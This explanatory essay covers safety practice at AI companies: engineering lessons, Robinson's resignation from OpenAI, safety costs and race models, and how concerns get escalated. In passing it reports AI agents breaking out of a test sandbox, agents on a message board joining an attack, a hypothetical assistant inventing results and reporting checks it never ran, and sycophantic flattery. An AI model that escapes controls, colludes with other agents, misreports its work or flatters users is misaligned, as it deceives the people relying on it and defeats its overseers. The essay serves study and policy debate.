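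High-assurance engineering projects often assign someone to imagine the worst, but experiments on team discussions have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a procedure. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Paperwork can help people work through a design, but it also becomes a formality when staff fill it in afterwards to satisfy an auditor.

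Kroll and colleagues offer one encouraging precedent from software. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers to keep services running, and many of them use an "error budget". If a company promises that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome, and they have to hold a formal review afterwards.

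The budget works because leaders accept the delay before anybody knows which launch it will affect. It also suits a business that loses money whenever its service is down. A company has less financial reason to follow a safety rule when the harm falls on outsiders, and Kroll and colleagues think that regulation may then have to push it to do so. The idea of a budget also doesn't carry over directly to safety, because a company can tolerate 43 minutes of downtime a month, but it would be strange to permit a set number of break-ins by its agents.

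### Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, what AI companies should borrow from other industries became a public dispute. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

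He argued that OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures are getting larger as the systems become more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express.

Robinson wanted the leading laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In passages quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aeroplanes, reactors or the financial system safe. This is one employee's recollection, but he worked in the part of the company where such people would have been most useful.

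OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and expanding real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, Mint reports. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face incident, which is a real answer to the charge of recklessness, but a company that pauses after an incident is still learning by trial and error. The reported reply also does not address Robinson's point about hiring people from other safety fields.

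"Guarantees" is a strong word, but a company that waits for problems to reveal which safeguards it needs must expect some problems. Aviation learns from accidents too, and Kroll and colleagues quote an industry saying that checklists "are written in blood". But aviation also collects reports of near misses and tests new aircraft extensively before they carry passengers.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

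Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded that he regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment". In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Brundage said the idea perhaps made sense briefly, around the time of GPT-3, but no longer did. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objected to releasing products with known flaws, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning.

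An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Brundage not to regret iterative deployment, which roon called "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people use the term to mean very different things. He didn't regret the advice to get some real-world experience, only that the term had given companies "license to sloppiness".

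Brundage's distinction seems right, and a company could apply it by asking before each release what it expects to learn. Suppose testers already know that Linnet sometimes invents appointment times. Selling it to 50 clinics would mostly confirm this while giving some patients false appointment times. If the company instead wants to know what patients write in their messages, it may need real patients, but one clinic with a receptionist reading every message would probably be enough to start with.

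Roon's defence has some support, because public use has revealed faults that tests missed, as with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. But it justifies continuing the practice too easily, because any outcome short of success can be counted as a lesson. Such lessons are useful only if the failures are small enough to recover from, and Robinson's complaint is that the failures are growing.

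The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly support either side, because it happened before release and customers' experience did not reveal the danger. Robinson's criticism applies to it only if "trial and error" includes what a company does with a model before release.

Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, mostly agreed with Robinson. He called the core of the critique, that safety engineering from other fields has not become established in AI, "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had been good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

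### Where the engineering comparison breaks down

Achiam had been making a similar case for years. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him. It is by a physicist who worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

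According to the physicist, those colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts. Then they tested it, recorded large amounts of data and compared the data with their calculations, because if a device passes a test but behaves differently from the prediction, there may be something about it that nobody has understood.

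With AI, the first step, specifying what the system should do, is already difficult. A bridge designer can state how far a bridge may sway under a given load and wind. A company would find it much harder to write a specification if it wanted an artificial general intelligence to build a huge business, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing company, because none existed. An AI that could do similar work would be valuable precisely because its owners could not specify the work in advance.

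The physicist doubts that it would help for the specification to list only what the AI must *not* do, such as break the law. If the AI follows the letter of the list, it will find loopholes however long the list is, and if it can follow the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys.

Some readers who commented on the essay were less pessimistic. One pointed out that companies already write long specifications for today's chatbots, on subjects such as weapons and medical advice. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting one kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. The physicist replied that a car can be extremely reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain. An AI that runs companies would work in conditions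 very different from those of any safe test, and only a deep understanding of the system would justify confidence that it would behave as well there.

A third reader proposed redundancy. If only a small share of AI systems misbehave, the others could watch them, much as institutions function despite some unreliable people. This would work better if the systems failed independently. Most of the agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack joined in, which suggests that copies of similar models may not reliably police one another.

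A fourth reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STAMP. Her methods start from unacceptable losses, so nobody has to describe every correct action. This reply seems the most useful because much of the equipment around a model is ordinary enough to specify. Engineers can't write down everything Linnet should do in a month of research, but they can require that its sandbox send no data to the internet and that a person respond to every severe alert within a set time. They can test both requirements. For a model that only handles bookings, they can also specify much of the task.

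This covers much of what went wrong in July 2026, but it works only if the barriers hold, and a capable model may search for gaps in them, which a reactor does not do. Kasirzadeh responds to such worries by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. That comparison is reassuring only while each failure stays limited, as a plane crash does, and the physicist fears a system whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

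He still regards high-reliability engineering practices as the bare minimum for a very powerful AI, even though nobody yet knows how to apply them to such a system. He thinks the AI will have to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize control, just as the spacecraft sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere. He guesses that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives or dispositions instead of its actions.

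Robinson largely agrees, though he is less worried about human extinction. "I don't think that alignment is an engineering problem," he said on *The Ezra Klein Show*. "I think it's a science problem." He thinks the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to do it, not a lack of effort or money. Mowshowitz thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for systems much smarter than people.

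A company could start on Robinson's first proposal this month by hiring people from aviation and nuclear power to work on its sandboxes, alerts and launch decisions. His second proposal is for new science that would ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. A company that followed this advice would have to hold back its next model without knowing how long the research would take.

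## What safety work costs and how competition discourages it

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several figures on the resources their safety work used, mostly days, staff or computing power. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing called safety efforts "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for spending on safety research.

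| Company | Measure | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models that use tools | About 20% on top of the inference compute it covers |
| OpenAI | Pause in RL on models meant for release, announced in August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Stop to training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an escape on 20 September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Delay to pre-training of its next frontier model, announced on 30 November | At least six weeks |
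| Anthropic | Technical staff moved to safety and security projects | Dozens, then more than 100 others |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research computing used for safety in a sample week in July | About 6% |

The 20 per cent applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, including its attempts at tasks during RL. Suppose Linnet's maker uses 100 units of computing power a month, 40 of them for monitored inference. Monitoring would add 8 units, or 8 per cent of the total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the 20 per cent as an estimate that varies between training and evaluation workloads. The total computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring has probably grown since August, because it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings.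 Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring, so the money has to come from profits or other work.

The pauses caused more disruption than their lengths suggest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, says the company acted because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks. It also stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads were still waiting in August, and OpenAI acknowledged "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security. The company gave priority to moving safety and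 alignment work to the secured systems, which suggests the restrictions had interrupted that work too.

The September stop was wider. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, and IT之家 says it lasted 11 days.

The dozens of technical staff whom Anthropic first moved to safety came mainly from the pre-training, RL and inference teams, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The more than 100 who are following them include some senior technical leaders. One hundred people is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz takes from the final prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But losing engineers who know how to train a frontier model probably slows the next one more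 than that percentage suggests.

Some of this work also protects the company's own property, so even a company with no interest in public safety would want much of it done. Anthropic is using the delay partly to make its model weights harder to steal, and it has built restricted computing clusters that help keep its research methods secret. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

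Acting late also led to delays and extra work. If OpenAI had connected its existing monitoring system to the hacking tests before the Hugging Face incident, it would have used some computing power and staff time, but it might have avoided part of the later pause and rebuilding.

### Why a few weeks matter

Anthropic warned investors that taking precautions its rivals do not take "could slow our capability gains". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes even if it has no new model to sell.

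Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up nearly half of it. Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up a smaller share of the lead over them.

When research moves faster, each week of delay loses more progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week halt to all such work would lose as much progress as a 12-week halt would have a year earlier. Anthropic postponed only the start of pre-training, so it probably lost less than that.

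### When skipping a precaution pays

Suppose Linnet's maker is deciding whether to take a precaution, such as another month of testing, while a rival prepares a similar model. Winning the market is worth 100 units to the company. Skipping the precaution raises its chance of winning by 0.1, so the expected gain from skipping it is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

The precaution would also reduce the chance of a serious accident by 0.02. The accident would do 2,000 units of harm to patients, other businesses and the company itself, so the precaution has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 2,000 = 40, four times the gain from skipping it. The net benefit to society is even larger than this comparison suggests, because much of what Linnet's maker gives up goes to its rival.

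But the company may bear only a tenth of the harm, through compensation and lost customers. It then compares a gain of 10 with a cost of 4, rather than 40, and skips the precaution. If it bore more than a quarter of the harm, its cost would exceed 10 and it would take the precaution, even if its managers cared no more about safety than before.

Suppose the rival faces the same decision. Each company starts with an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one skips the precaution, it gains 10 at the other's expense. If both skip it, the advantages cancel out. Each company that skips also bears 4 of the expected harm it causes. The first number in each cell is the result for Linnet's maker, and the second is for its rival.

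| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Linnet's maker takes the precaution | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| Linnet's maker skips it | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

Linnet's maker and its rival each get 6 more by skipping the precaution, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and end up with 46 each, when they could have had 50. Outsiders bear another 72 of expected harm. This situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, explains how a company can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while skipping the precaution until the rule takes effect.

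### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more extreme contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum called *μ*. A larger *μ* makes skill more important than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
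- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, for a payoff of nearly *s* − *d*. If the second team lets the leader win, it receives (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better when *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore limits its safety level to *d*/*e*, or chooses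 full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. The expected gap between first and second place is a third of *μ* with two teams but only a sixth with five, so a leader whose rivals can see its position has less room to take precautions.

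Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that can see how far behind it is knows exactly how much safety it must give up to catch up. Suppose two teams have full enmity and *μ* is 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster averages about 67 per cent.

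In the earlier example, Linnet's maker skipped the precaution because outsiders bore most of the harm. In this race, the teams take large risks even though a disaster leaves all of them with nothing, including the winner, because they also lose so much if a rival wins. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to stop a race like this one.

Parts of the model resemble the industry in 2026. Leads are short, and governments and companies describe losing in drastic terms. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both positions correspond to high enmity towards a foreign rival in the model.

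Other parts of the model are less realistic. Its teams choose a safety level once, only one team can win, and more safety always means less speed. Real companies sell many products and can change their procedures after an accident. Safety can also save time by preventing problems like the one at OpenAI, which had to interrupt its own training after agents escaped. The equation *s* = *d*/*e* therefore helps explain why a narrow lead is dangerous, but it is unsuitable for estimating the chance of a real disaster.

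### Cooperation between rivals

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, even though customers, courts and regulators give them some reasons to be careful. But they treat this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, and ask what makes cooperation more likely.

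A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same and all of them benefit. It also has more reason if it loses little by being careful alone, gains little by taking advantage of careful rivals, and loses a lot when nobody is careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest correcting false beliefs about rivals, sharing safety research, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

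In the table above, skipping the precaution is better whatever the rival does, so trust would make no difference. Small changes to the numbers make trust decisive. Suppose the precaution is worth 15 to Linnet's maker, getting ahead of a careful rival is worth 10, and falling behind a careless one loses the company 20. The company should then take the precaution if its rival does, and skip it otherwise. If *p* is the chance that the rival will skip, a company that takes the precaution gives up an expected 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 10 + 10*p*. This is less than 15 only when *p* is below one-half. Two companies that both want to be careful could therefore each skip the precaution because they suspect the other will.

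In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders complain that they make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and they want shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

The complaint is plausible but convenient, since a company that cannot see inside its rivals can always assume the worst. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has at least not used it as a reason to wait. In September he accepted that safety cases and monitoring have real costs and argued that companies should start this work before any new law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote.

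OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It hopes the measure will help companies agree on capability thresholds that a model may pass only with sufficient safeguards. In the race model, releasing this information on its own could do harm, because rivals would learn how far they need to go to catch up. The information would be more useful as part of an agreement, but the race model doesn't include agreements. Even with one, perplexity would show when a rival had reached a threshold but not whether it had installed the safeguards.

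### Signs of pressure

Staff at OpenAI complained about competition for resources well before the incidents of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's long-term safety team, said on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would delay releases if necessary to meet its safety standard.

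City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relies on a Financial Times investigation from April 2025, reports that safety testers had only days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models.

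Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, so the drop in testing time from months to days doesn't measure how much safety was lost. But some steps are hard to speed up. If a tester discovers on the fifth day of a seven-day test that Linnet behaves strangely after two days of continuous work, there is barely time to repeat the run once, let alone fix the fault and test the fix.

These reports are now old, and OpenAI has since added evaluations and safety cases during development. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow down releases. Testing overall probably takes longer than it did in April 2025, but these changes do not show how many days a tester now gets with a finished model, which is the figure to compare with the Financial Times report.

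Anthropic made its clearest concession to competition in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that sets out which safeguards its models need. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would not pause unless it also had a significant lead over a competitor.

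A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the most capable systems, and the careful company loses its influence. But the change also makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest. The leader in the race model likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached the level below, ASL-3. This included both the capability thresholds and the tests that would warn when a model was approaching them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had defined the ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy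 was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The episode is weaker evidence of competitive pressure, because a company may revise a policy after learning that its first version was impractical.

### Commercial reasons to be careful

Customers give companies some reason to invest in safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic's safety work helps its sales because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. In the worked example, if the precaution won Linnet's maker hospital contracts worth 7, the company would count its total benefit as 7 + 4 = 11 and take the precaution.

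Anthropic was less certain when it addressed investors. Wang and Soni report that the draft prospectus predicted that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but described the returns on safety investment as unclear. Buying patterns are also mixed. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, the open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 per cent in April to over half in August, according to Yeni Şafak, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Some customers will evidently pay more for Claude, though they may be paying for better code rather than safety.

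Customers pay mainly for protection from harms that affect them. A hospital has good reason to avoid a booking assistant that loses appointments, but much less reason to pay extra because Linnet refuses to help a stranger make a weapon or because its maker uses a more secure sandbox.

Safety may also help companies recruit. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention the practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

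Investors have reason to worry about accidents too. Investment researcher Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was what misbehaving models would mean for the companies' ability to grow (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives every company an interest in its rivals' safety, but it also weakens the reward for being careful, because a careful company can still suffer for a competitor's accident.

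Liability could make a company pay for more of the harm it causes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic told investors it could be sued over harm from its models. But victims must trace their losses to a particular company and, under the fault-based rules that Amodei supports, must also prove that it failed to take reasonable care. If victims recovered their full losses in only one case in five, Linnet's maker would expect to pay for 20 per cent of the harm, which is still below the 25 per cent at which the precaution starts to save it money.

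A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If Linnet's maker were worth 300 and caused an accident costing 2,000, it could pay at most 15 per cent of the damage, even if every victim won in court. Anthropic is rich enough to pay for most ordinary accidents, so this limit matters mainly for catastrophes. Amodei argues that companies need regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks liability alone does not give them the right incentives.

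### Companies that paused anyway

Competition does not always stop companies from delaying frontier models. Wang and Soni report that some analysts and experts expected no company to delay while its rivals carried on, because any delay could give those rivals an advantage. But OpenAI paused in August, when Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, and stopped work on its most capable models again in September. Anthropic announced its own delay in November, which Amodei said no incident had prompted.

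Some of this caution is easy to explain without assuming much sacrifice. OpenAI acted after embarrassing failures, and another break-in might have hurt it more than the lost weeks did. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI says the August measures "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Even so, the two pauses show that a leading company can stop important work without waiting for its rivals to stop too.

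The Anthropic delay is harder to assess. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic still kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

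Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice with its model Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic is again the source, but four months without general release is a long time in a business that depends heavily on new models.

Anthropic's new waiting period is probably less of a burden. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt if the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could check those decisions.

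When Amodei announced the November delay, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, they rose 15.9 per cent in a day, WPXI reports. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so some funds had to buy the shares. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution. In June SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that investors might turn on Anthropic if it seemed too slow and too safe, and the rise does count against the idea that they would do so immediately.

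Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety by January. By then rivals will have had longer to catch up, so each further week of delay will hurt the company more, and it will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough while it is losing time.

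## Who decides inside a company

Competition gives a company reasons to launch on time, but a handful of people decide whether it does. An executive who could delay the launch seldom reads a model's transcripts, and so can act only on what others report. The engineer who first notices a fault can seldom delay anything. Escalation means passing the engineer's concern up towards that executive. A veto is the power to stop the work even if others want to continue.

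### From a worry to a delay

Suppose that three weeks before Linnet's launch, an engineer reading samples of its work finds that it sometimes reports checks it never ran. Her concern has to get through five steps.

1. She decides whether to mention it. Most oddities are harmless, she has a deadline of her own, and her annual review rewards finished features.
2. She looks for the person responsible. The training team thinks it is a testing problem, and the testing team thinks it is a training problem.
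3. Her manager decides whether to pass it on, and shortens it. "Linnet invented results in 9 of the 400 tasks I read" becomes "some honesty issues, under investigation".
4. The safety team ranks it against everything else that arrived that week.
5. The executives hear one line about it at the launch meeting, after the sales forecast, and make their choice.

If a serious concern has to pass through five steps and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has about a 33 per cent chance of delaying the launch. This can happen even when everyone behaves well, because somebody has to filter the reports. Letting the engineer write straight to the executives would remove three steps and raise the chance to 64 per cent, but the executives would then receive every report of a harmless oddity as well.

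Companies' published policies can be vague about how to escalate an incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 10 per cent for escalation, because the framework mentioned the involvement of senior decision-makers but gave no procedure.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) requires more than a clear route. It counts a person as having control only if that person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by not doing so. The last condition is unusual, and hardly anyone on the route in the example meets it, although everyone there has something to lose by speaking up.

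### What people who raise concerns report

Researchers have interviewed people whose job is to raise such concerns, mostly under the name of AI ethics or responsible AI. These people deal with unfair or intrusive products more often than with escaping agents, but they face similar pressures from managers and launch dates. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is based on interviews with 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, conducted in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, including four machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics.

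Often nobody knew who was responsible for the problem. One of Rakova's interviewees kept encountering the question "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs. The people Metcalf and colleagues met were also unsure where in the hierarchy they belonged. Some companies might put them under a chief technical officer and others under the chief legal counsel. That choice probably affects how a company handles a concern, since a chief technical officer can change how engineers train a model, while a lawyer is more likely to ask whether anyone could sue.

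Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said their main problem was a lack of support from leaders. Launch deadlines were another problem. Product teams were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when there was little time left to change it. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them during design. This supports the case for early safety work, although it is the interviewees' own view of when their advice is useful.

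An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that employers reward staff for revenue, launches and clicks. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff that the researchers attended, someone raised the problem of how to include ethics in annual performance reviews.

One of Ali's interviewees, an intern called James in the study, worked at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anybody produce evidence that strong. The rule put the whole burden of proof on the people with the concern, and it required them to prove an effect on future revenue, which was the kind of effect they were least able to prove.

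Several people told Rakova and colleagues that others at work listened to them because they were senior. This is unfortunate, because the junior staff who read transcripts are often the first to see a fault. Executives can also mistake silence for good news. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

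Without formal authority, ethics staff relied on persuasion and personal contacts, and frequent reorganisations destroyed those contacts. One interviewee, James, had three bosses in three months. Another, Dave, left the company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it.

These complaints seem to be widespread. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. The review also found progress, especially in the later studies. Some companies had replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some had set up oversight boards with members from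 several departments.

The three-quarters figure is a share of studies, not of companies. People who do this work have a reason to think it deserves more attention, and those with the worst experiences may be the most willing to talk or the most afraid to. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. The research is therefore good for understanding how a concern gets lost but not for estimating how often that happens, and almost none of it describes a company training a frontier model.

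### Three warnings at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It began to reverse the update three days later because the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that its standard tests had gone well and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so the testers had only an impression to set against these results, and the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a launch in future even when the numbers looked good.

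The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were more specific. In September 2026 The New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next reprinted, that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

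This concern reached people with the power to act, and they put the release date first. A better reporting channel would not have changed that, but a person with a veto and no responsibility for the release date might have. The alert of 27 June failed lower in the hierarchy, when the staff on call found the agents' message board and advised that the test could continue.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The Times that the company takes all security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety issues and recognises "a need to move faster". The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, relied on messages it had seen and on employees who spoke anonymously. But in his reported reply, Pusateri did not dispute that the emails existed.

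Hindsight is a bigger difficulty, because reporters hear about the warnings that came true. If executives receive 100 warnings a year and 99 come to nothing, ignoring any one of them may look sensible at the time. But these employees were asking for something fairly easy, since OpenAI already had a monitoring system that it could have used on the tests. A precaution that easy is worth taking even if the warning isn't very likely to be right.

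Outsiders, like the ethics staff in the interview studies, can also depend on knowing the right person. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT got nowhere through the official programme, and reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

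### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on monitoring its models: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

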